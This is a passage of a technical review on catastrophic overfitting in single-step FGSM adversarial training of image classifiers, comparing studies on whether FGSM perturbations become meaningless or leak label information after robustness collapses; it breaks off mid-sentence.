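# Do single-step adversarial perturbations become meaningless after catastrophic overfitting?

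## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden loss of robustness

Single-step adversarial training uses relatively little computation to make an image classifier resist small changes to its input that are designed to cause errors. It alters every training image with a one-step attack and trains the network on the altered version. This often produces useful robustness, but training can fail abruptly. Within about an epoch, or one pass through the training data, the network loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the one-step attack. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting and disagree about what happens to the one-step perturbations afterwards.

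### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Most of the work discussed here limits it with a budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so budgets are usually written with a denominator of 255. The usual budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range, and harder tests use 16/255. The standard dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

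Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how badly the network does on an image x with the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a stricter goal, which is to make the worst loss within the budget small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

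The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that raises the network's loss most while keeping every entry within ε. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the perturbation an attack finds, and a weaker attack gives a weaker guarantee.

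### FGSM: one step along the gradient

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It replaces the loss near the image with a straight-line approximation. Writing g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values,

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ \approx\ L(\theta,\,x,\,y)+\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i .$$

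The attacker controls only the sum, and the sum has a separate term for each pixel value. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation under the approximation is therefore

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, whether its gradient is large or tiny, and the whole computation takes one gradient.

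A simple linear classifier shows why such faint changes matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose the classifier computes a score by multiplying each value by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. At ε = 8/255, changing one value moves the score by only about 0.0003. FGSM changes every value in the direction that moves the score toward the wrong class, for a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image whose score was 0.5 on the correct side of the threshold would now be misclassified. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.017, because most of the changes would cancel.

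For a linear classifier of this kind, FGSM is exact. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error of a logistic regression classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, FGSM's accuracy depends on how close the loss is to linear around the input, a property known as local linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are linear enough for the attack to work, and it does fool them. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that the clean image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM's success is therefore poor evidence that the loss stays linear out to ε.

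The 2014 paper also introduced training on FGSM examples. For one network trained on handwritten digits, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test used only FGSM attacks, and such a test cannot detect catastrophic overfitting.

### Stronger attacks and what they cost

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps where FGSM takes one. Starting from a perturbation δ⁰, usually random, it repeats

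$$\delta^{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and the clipping brings any value that has left the budget back to its edge. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. Since the attack computes a fresh gradient at every new point, it can follow a curved loss that would mislead FGSM. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That is decent evidence, if not proof, that PGD comes close to the worst that a gradient-based attack can do. Their network, trained on seven-step PGD at 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

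PGD still needs useful gradients. Without them, it can miss errors that exist and make a network look robust, which is called gradient masking. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which guards against this by combining four attacks: two versions of PGD that need no tuning, FAB, and Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

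Strong attacks are practical in a final test but make training slow, because the program must attack every batch of images afresh. PGD with N steps needs N gradient computations for the attack and one more to update the weights, whereas FGSM needs one for each. By that count, seven-step PGD should take four times as long per epoch as FGSM, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured almost exactly that ratio, at 105 seconds against 25. Their better-known comparison is six minutes of FGSM training against 80 hours of PGD training, but most of that gap comes from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same two changes, PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes.

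Recent timings show a similar pattern. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports about two hours for PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest fast methods that make two passes through the network per batch. Simpler single-step methods are even faster. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods under one protocol. PGD took 6,954 seconds, while FGSM with a random start took 1,902 seconds, a little over half an hour. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the two methods took about 7.9 and 2.3 hours, respectively.

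### The random start, and the name

Before the term "catastrophic overfitting" was in use, Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks trained on FGSM examples at large perturbation budgets overfit to those examples and showed no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM produced much the same perturbations as PGD and was a reasonable substitute. Many researchers concluded that FGSM training was an ineffective defence.

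Wong and colleagues reopened the case with a small change. Their method, FGSM-RS, first draws a random perturbation from within the budget, then takes one FGSM step from there, then clips the result to the budget. They trained several variants for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked each with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
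|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM-RS | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Surprisingly, the 46.06% matched the published figures for PGD training, although PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in that study. The two networks that scored zero classify clean images about as well as the robust ones or better, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have no reason to reject them.

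In the failed runs, a reasonably robust network fell to 0% accuracy under PGD over a couple of epochs, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. This accuracy fell even on the training images, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model is accurate on its training images but not on new ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, described the failure more generally as overfitting to the weak attack used in training. Accuracy under that attack jumps while accuracy under a stronger one collapses, on both training and test images. They found the same failure with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that computes a step length for each image, but the decline took about thirty epochs.

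With a random start, single-step training tolerates larger perturbation budgets but can still collapse. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs of 200 epochs, plain FGSM training collapsed at budgets above 5/255, and FGSM-RS with a step equal to the budget collapsed above 8/255. Even at 8/255, FGSM-RS failed once the step exceeded the budget, which rules out the 10/255 step that worked best for Wong and colleagues in a much shorter run. Results also depend on the random seed. Across three runs of FGSM-RS that differed only in their seed, Pan and Yao found an average AutoAttack accuracy of 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, against 0.1 for PGD training.

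### The course of a collapse

Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while it remained robust to FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every few batches. The steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch.

Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack also changed direction. Pan measured the cosine between its direction and the one PGD finds (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones), and this cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same interval. Finer sampling showed that the cosine began falling 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, too short a lead to show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

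Images also lose robustness at different times. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The images that became vulnerable early tended to be those on which the correct class had only a small lead over the next-highest class.

A weak attack can fail to reveal catastrophic overfitting. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the network, a clear case of gradient masking. Claims about whether a defence has prevented catastrophic overfitting therefore depend heavily on the attack used to test it.

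For counting such events, Pan uses an operational definition with three conditions, all measured on held-out images:

- accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch;
- it stays below 10% for the next three epochs;
- accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

The middle condition excludes dips from which the network recovers, and the last excludes runs that have broken down and classify nothing well. The thresholds suit CIFAR-10 but fit less well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where the single-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached only 21% to 33% under PGD-10 and so could hardly fall by 30 points. The definition would probably also miss the DeepFool decline, which was too slow, and one of Pan's runs, which used a more elaborate training method. In that run, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59%, although accuracy under AutoAttack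 on the test set was below 8%.

After a network collapses, a longer FGSM perturbation can do less damage than a shorter one. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed a training run just before its collapse and tested the network batch by batch, scaling the FGSM perturbation to different lengths. While the network was still robust, longer perturbations did more damage. As PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero, accuracy on the FGSM examples was about the same at 20%, 60% and 100% of the full step. About 250 batches after the fall began, the perturbation did the most damage at about a fifth of its full length, and accuracy recovered as they lengthened it towards the size used in training.

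Throughout catastrophic overfitting, the program still computes a full-length FGSM perturbation for every batch, adds it to the images and updates the weights on the result. Researchers disagree about what this perturbation still does once the network resists only FGSM. Pan thinks the attack no longer does anything, so the network is in effect training on clean images. Others hold that the perturbation still carries information about the label and that the network has learned to use it.

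## The case that the perturbations become meaningless

Pan argues that the attack no longer does anything because FGSM relies on a weak straight-line approximation of the loss. If the loss bends sharply before the edge of the budget, the attack can land where the network makes no error. The network then trains on images that contain no real attack, so training no longer pushes it to stay robust to PGD.

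A made-up example shows how FGSM can fail when the loss is curved. Suppose that moving a fraction k of the way along the FGSM step changes the loss by 4k(1 − k). The slope at the image is 4, so the linear approximation predicts that the full step will raise the loss by 4. In fact, the full step leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss peaks halfway along, where it has risen by 1. FGSM would therefore train the network on a harmless perturbation, even though PGD could find the one at the peak.

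Much of the published evidence for the view that the perturbations become meaningless shows only that they stop being adversarial, meaning that they no longer raise the loss. Such a perturbation can still be meaningful. For example, it might lower the loss by helping the network recognise the image.

### Solutions that weaken the attack

FGSM training replaces the worst case within the budget with the point that FGSM picks:

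$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ appear in both the loss and the attack, so the loss can be small either because the network is robust or because its gradients produce a weak attack. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, credit Tramèr and colleagues' *Ensemble Adversarial Training* with showing that single-step training converges to degenerate minima where the attack is weak because gradient masking makes the linear approximation unreliable. Such networks resist FGSM examples computed from their own gradients, but one-step examples computed on another network still fool them.

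Each update lowers the loss at the point FGSM has just picked. It treats the perturbation as fixed, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero and no gradient passes through it to the weights. Training therefore does not optimize directly for these solutions, and any weakening of the next attack is a side effect.

To detect that damage, Vivek and Babu computed a ratio for a given budget:

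$$R_\varepsilon=\frac{\text{loss on the perturbed images}}{\text{loss on the same images without the perturbation}}$$

Vivek and Babu trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Under single-step training the ratio rose, then fell rapidly, and was below one after about 2,000 iterations. Under multi-step training it rose and levelled off. They also measured the network's loss on FGSM examples made with a separate, normally trained network, and this loss began to rise just as the ratio began to fall. The network was becoming more vulnerable to another network's perturbations while its own gradients produced weaker ones. They concluded that training was continuing "without useful adversarial samples".

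The ratio supports that conclusion, but it fits poorly with the stronger claim that the perturbation is meaningless. A perturbation with no effect would leave the loss unchanged and give a ratio of one. A ratio below one means the network has a lower loss on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. Vivek and Babu treated any value below one as a failed attack and did not ask why the perturbation lowered the loss.

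### The loss stops being locally linear

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for the cause in the shape of the loss. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

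If the loss is linear throughout the budget, the gradient is the same everywhere and the alignment is 1. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image barely predicts the gradient a short distance away.

They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Before catastrophic overfitting, FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions.

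This account helps explain why single-step training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for any perturbation budget, a single-layer convolutional network with random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 when the numbers of filters and image patches are very large. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85. So FGSM can approximate the loss well at the start, but training later destroys that property.

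It also offers a different reason for the benefit of a random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the corners of the budget, where each pixel value changes by exactly ε. PGD training still reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% without the restriction, so variety inside the budget was unnecessary. They argued instead that the random start shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is usually better over a shorter distance. With step size α and d pixel values, the average length is at most

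$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}\ .$$

For the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommended, this is about 0.89 of the full FGSM length, roughly the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. When training was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with the 7/255 step reached 45.35% robust accuracy and the random-start version reached 45.60%. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

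However, perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. A later method, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise and does not clip the result, so its perturbations are larger. It still avoids catastrophic overfitting in settings where plain FGSM fails.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single convolutional layer with four filters at 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On a clean image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, so the activation function set them to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive. Each switch changes which parts of the network contribute to the gradient, so the gradients at the clean and noisy images had little in common. When the researchers set this filter to zero, the alignment between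 the two gradients rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

The filter experiment shows what destroys alignment in a small network, but not that low alignment causes the collapse, since both change together. GradAlign, their training penalty for low alignment, provides better evidence because it prevented collapse at every budget they tried. This is fairly convincing evidence that FGSM training needs a nearly linear loss. But the same small network makes the word "meaningless" questionable, because its dominant filter responds more strongly to small perturbations than the other filters do.

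### Errors closer to the image

Low alignment shows that the gradient changes within the budget, but not where the errors are. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, searched for errors along the FGSM direction. They took images that the network classified correctly both without a perturbation and with the full FGSM step, then tested 100 points in between. They defined distortion as the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of those points.

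Plots of the loss before and after an update show how such errors arise. Before the update, the network classified an image of a dog correctly along the whole FGSM step. After training on the batch, it still classified the endpoint correctly but misclassified a range of points partway along the step. Further training widened this range. This is consistent with how FGSM training works, since the update lowers the loss at the endpoint but doesn't constrain the points before it.

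Two other measurements supported the same conclusion. As the network collapsed, the perturbations found by seven-step PGD became smaller on average, because the network now misclassified points closer to the image. The squared length of the loss gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value.

Distortion also tracked the loss and recovery of robustness in a longer run of 200 epochs with a random start. It first appeared at epoch 22, when PGD accuracy fell sharply, and disappeared around epoch 45, when robustness returned. At about epoch 72, distortion reappeared and robustness was lost again, this time for the rest of training. Two kinds of multi-step training showed no distortion at any point. The recovery is useful evidence because it means distortion and robustness changed together three times, and a single simultaneous change could easily be a coincidence.

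Kim and colleagues concluded that the problem was the fixed size of the step, "not the direction of the attack". Their method avoided collapse by testing several points along the FGSM step and training on the nearest one that caused an error. As a control, they ran plain single-step training with the same average perturbation size in each epoch, but used that size for every image. That run collapsed, so choosing the size separately for each image mattered.

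If this is right, the FGSM direction in a collapsed network is still useful, and the attack steps too far along it. But the distortion measure alone cannot settle this, because it does not compare the FGSM direction with random sign perturbations of the same size. A network that strongly amplifies noise might also fail on those.

A one-step attack can fail by undershooting as well as by overshooting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli compared collapse under FGSM with collapse under one-step DeepFool by plotting slices of the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction changes. Under FGSM, a new boundary formed along the perturbation, much as Kim and colleagues found. Under DeepFool, no such boundary formed, and a larger perturbation remained more harmful than a smaller one. The attack failed because the perturbations it computed became too short to cause errors.

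A steep gradient could explain why DeepFool's perturbations shrink. DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the correct class's lead by the size of the gradient, so a very steep gradient at the image makes the boundary appear closer than it is. FGSM's perturbations have a fixed length, so they cannot shrink. The two methods fail in geometrically different ways, but in both cases a linear estimate made at the image stops predicting what happens further away. This is the best reason to think that the problem lies in one-step estimates generally rather than in FGSM in particular.

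### Patterns added to the images

These studies describe how the loss changes but barely explain why the network would develop such a shape. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues tried to cause a collapse deliberately in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), and they describe the resulting perturbations as pointing in "meaningless directions".

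Their method was to add a faint pattern v(y) to each image, chosen by its label:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Each CIFAR-10 class had its own pattern, a coarse arrangement of +1s and −1s, and β set its strength. The patterns came from low-frequency waves, which vary slowly across an image and overlap with the content of natural photographs. A network could now classify an image from the pattern, the original photograph, or both.

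A simplified two-class problem shows when the pattern is enough. Suppose that the photographs themselves can contain up to an amount γ of the pattern, in either direction. A linear classifier that reads only the pattern classifies clean images perfectly if β is greater than γ, but resists every perturbation of size ε only if

$$\beta\ \ge\ \varepsilon+\gamma .$$

Between these two thresholds, the pattern is enough for clean accuracy but not for robustness. The calculation measures perturbations by their overall length rather than their largest pixel change, so it explains the idea but does not predict the exact values for CIFAR-10.

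In the team's setup, FGSM training on the original images did not collapse at a budget of 6/255. With added patterns of strength 2/255, the network did not use the patterns and stayed robust. With patterns of 20/255, it relied on them and was almost perfectly robust. With patterns of 8/255, robust accuracy fell to zero. The team also induced collapses with random patterns, on several other datasets and in a larger network. Because they changed only the training data, these experiments are much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation observed during training.

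#### What the network learned

To find out which information the network was using at β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the researchers tested it on images with the correct patterns, images without patterns, and images with each class's pattern replaced by another class's. A network trained with PGD did best with the correct patterns but still classified some images correctly in the other two sets, so it was using both the photographs and the patterns. An ordinarily trained network was nearly perfect with the correct patterns, no better than guessing without them, and almost always wrong when they were swapped, so it was using only the patterns.

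The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like the ordinarily trained one. In a further test, simple classifiers were trained to recognise the original photographs from the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Their accuracy rose throughout PGD training. Under FGSM it rose at a similar rate at first, then declined after the collapse.

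This is probably the best evidence that the attack loses its influence on training, since the network ends up relying on the same information as one trained without an attack. But all three test sets measure how the network processes an image before an attack, so they leave open how it responds to an FGSM perturbation.

#### What happened to the perturbations

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then measured the cosine between each FGSM perturbation and the pattern for the image's class. Before the collapse, the perturbations clearly overlapped with the patterns, as expected of an attack on information the network was using. Afterwards the overlap quickly fell to the level of two random vectors, although the network now depended on the patterns even more. The perturbations' energy also moved from mostly low frequencies, where the patterns were, to high frequencies, which appear as fine-grained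 noise.

At the same time, the loss became far more curved. The team estimated curvature from the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope changes in the direction where the loss curves most, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD but increased sharply under FGSM, where it ended at 100 times the PGD value. The pattern was similar in training on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

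They explain the early rise by arguing that the network has to combine the patterns with the photographs to become robust, which requires a less linear function. To test this, they removed from the photographs everything that overlapped with the patterns. FGSM training then did not collapse at any of the strengths and budgets they had tried before, and curvature stayed low. They also constructed a family of classification problems in which a linear rule is accurate on clean data but no linear rule is robust. This proves that robustness can require extra non-linearity, but not that it does on CIFAR-10.

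In their account, the network becomes more non-linear in order to be robust, and the added curvature eventually stops FGSM from working. With no effective attack to resist, the network drops the difficult features of the photographs and keeps the easy patterns. They call this collapse a "learning shortcut".

It is less certain how much of this applies to ordinary images. Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at the usual budget of 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same filtered images. At 16/255, no amount of filtering prevented the collapse. High-frequency content therefore matters at 8/255 but cannot be the only cause.

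#### Whether "meaningless" is the right word

The argument is weak where it moves from "unrelated to the patterns" to "meaningless". Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also examined PGD perturbations in the same collapsed networks. These had also stopped following the patterns, but they still fooled the network. A perturbation can therefore look as meaningless as an FGSM perturbation by this test and still have a large effect on a collapsed network.

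The test can also detect only one kind of meaning, a match with patterns that the researchers inserted. It could not detect another regularity that the network had learned to recognise, and the shift to high frequencies shows that the perturbations had not become random in every respect. The experiment does establish that FGSM no longer targets the features the network uses to classify clean images.

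Curvature can also make stronger attacks fail. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes and added patterns, even multi-step PGD failed to find errors after catastrophic overfitting, and finding them required AutoAttack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute this to the same increase in curvature, which would make this case a severe form of gradient masking.

### Drift in the weights

Pan makes the strongest claim, writing that after the collapse "the training attack has become a no-op". The main evidence is from the checkpoints saved every 100 batches, where the cosine similarity between the attack's perturbations and PGD's fell to zero as robustness collapsed and clean accuracy rose. One would expect clean accuracy to rise if the attack had stopped interfering with training.

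If the perturbations had no effect, however, the network would be equally accurate on FGSM examples and clean images. Kim and colleagues found that their collapsed networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 95.1% of the FGSM versions. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 26.2% and 49.0%. The perturbations therefore still affect the network's predictions, even if they no longer work as attacks. A cosine of zero between FGSM and PGD perturbations is consistent with this, since it shows only that FGSM no longer points where a stronger attack would.

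Pan also gives a different explanation of how the network gets into this state. The training program also kept an exponential moving average of the weights, a running average updated with each new set. During the collapse, the averaged network stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. Pan did this for twelve pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it.

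Along all twelve paths, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the six paths that ended in collapsed weights, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the last part of the path. Pan calls such a direction "blind" because moving along it hardly changes the training loss but greatly reduces robustness. Since the gradient of the training loss is tiny in that direction, training does not push the weights back, and random variation between batches can move them along it.

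Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe a shortcut in which the network gains by collapsing, because it can reach high accuracy with easy features, whereas in Pan's account it gains almost nothing and drifts. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This favours the view that the network gains, since training tries to reduce the loss on FGSM examples.

Pan's use of averaged weights as the starting point may partly hide such a gain. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than unaveraged weights, which fluctuate from batch to batch. A collapse could therefore reduce the loss compared with the unaveraged weights just before it, but not compared with the averaged weights. A path between the unaveraged weights before and after the collapse would be a more direct test.

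The averaged network's survival is also weaker evidence than it appears. Each update gives the new weights a share of only 0.0005, so 100 batches after a collapse the average is still about 95% older weights. It could hardly lose its robustness in that time, whatever caused the collapse. Pan argues that random drift cancels out in the average. But if the weights drift randomly and their mean squared displacement grows with the number of steps, that of a plain running average grows too, at about a third of the rate, so averaging would delay the drift without removing it. In four of 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs whose current weights collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed as well, 6 to 24 epochs later.

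Pan also acknowledges that the assumption of unbiased drift fails for plain FGSM training, where a steady bias shifts the average. The detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, so although they show convincingly that robustness can vanish while the training loss barely changes, they do not show that random drift is the reason.

### Is this the consensus?

He, Li and colleagues (2023) describe this view as a consensus, though they argue against it in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They say earlier researchers "directly or implicitly" held that the perturbation becomes meaningless after catastrophic overfitting, so that the network recognises FGSM examples in the same way as clean images. They cite papers by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Kim and colleagues, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues.

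Only the last of these clearly supports calling the perturbations meaningless. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the word "meaningless" and argue that the network returns to the features it would learn without an attack, but they did not test whether it processes FGSM examples and clean images in the same way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion claim more narrowly that FGSM can no longer find the perturbation that raises the loss most. One could infer that FGSM's perturbations have become useless for training, and perhaps this is what He and colleagues mean by "implicitly". But Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not claim that these perturbations have no effect, and they may still affect the network in other ways even if they do a poor job of maximizing the loss.

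Kim and colleagues' work fits poorly with the claim that the perturbations become meaningless. They hold that the perturbation's direction is right and only its length is wrong, and their method depends on finding errors along that direction. They also point out that after catastrophic overfitting, networks are more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network treats the two alike.

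Three papers would be weak evidence of a consensus even if they agreed. Vivek and Babu's conclusion that the useful adversarial examples disappear is close to the view that He and colleagues describe, and Pan's "no-op", published three years after their paper, is closer still. All these researchers, including He and colleagues, believe that FGSM stops supplying the errors that the network needs to train on. They disagree about whether the network ignores the perturbation or, as He and colleagues argue from a test with randomly assigned labels, reads the label from it.

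## The case that the perturbations carry information the network uses

FGSM needs the correct label to compute a perturbation, and the result can give that label away. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y ,$$

where $z_k$ is the network's score for class k and $p_k$ is the probability it gives that class. The sum is the same for every label, and only the last term depends on y. A CIFAR-10 image can therefore have ten different FGSM perturbations, one for each label an attacker might supply. Each one aims to make its own label less likely. But a network that learned to tell the ten apart could get the label from the perturbation and would not need the photograph.

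### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that a network classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, years before the term "catastrophic overfitting" existed. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They turned half of every batch into FGSM examples, with a random budget of up to 16/255 for each image. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean validation images, compared with 86.2% under FGSM at 2/255, 88.7% at 8/255 and 87.0% at 16/255.

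They called this effect label leaking. They define a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack used the true label but misclassifies it when a corresponding attack did not. They believe that a one-step attack that uses the true label changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn to recognise the change.

To check, they trained and tested a network with a one-step attack that ignores the true label and moves the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. This network scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on perturbed ones, so the attack still lowered accuracy. The advantage on perturbed images also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because the perturbations they produce are more varied.

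Another of their comparisons suggests that the true label matters a great deal. After 90,000 training steps, a network trained on ordinary FGSM examples reached 85.3% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. When they computed the training perturbations from the network's predicted label instead, it reached 40.9%, barely above the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. The two training attacks differ only on images the network misclassifies, so nearly all of the apparent robustness seems to have come from training on those images.

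It is unclear whether the network that leaked labels had collapsed in the sense used in later work, because Kurakin and colleagues report multi-step results for the network whose training attack did not use true labels. That network classified only 1.5% of images correctly under a multi-step version of the attack at 16/255. Computing the perturbation without the true label is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

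Label leaking can also be too weak to notice. In the handwritten-digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014, Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. FGSM caused many more errors than the leaks prevented, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy and nobody had noticed the leaking.

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) saw the same rise in accuracy even when they generated adversarial images without true labels, which counts against the idea that the network simply picks up a leaked label. They offered a different explanation, based on the correlation they measured between the gradient at a clean CIFAR-10 image and the gradient at its FGSM version. In a network trained on one-step examples, the average correlation was slightly negative for perturbations between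 about 1/255 and 3/255. This means that going further in the original direction lowers the loss, so accuracy can recover as the perturbation grows.

This explains how accuracy could recover, but not how it could rise ten points above the clean level. The loss would have to fall well below its starting value, and a slightly negative correlation over a narrow range gives no reason to expect that. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that recognised the label from a full-length perturbation would have a loss that rises and then falls. Testing whether the label itself matters requires changing the label while keeping the photograph the same.

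### Testing with random labels

He and colleagues ran that test on collapsed networks. They describe an FGSM example as a combination of data-information, which comes from the image, and self-information, which comes from the network's weights and the label used in the attack. They call it self-fitting when a network learns to classify by the self-information. Because the self-information in every training example encodes the correct label, self-fitting is a shortcut to a low training loss. It fails on clean images, which contain no self-information, and on other attacks, which encode it differently or not at all.

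He and colleagues do not give a formula that splits an example into these parts, and it is hard to see how one could, because the network receives the image and the perturbation added together, and the perturbation depends on the image. They illustrate the distinction with two extremes. If the perturbation depended only on the network, all images would share it, and training might protect only against that pattern. If it depended only on the image, training could protect only against attackers who have no access to the network's gradients.

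What they can do is hold the image fixed and vary the label. They assigned each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation from it:

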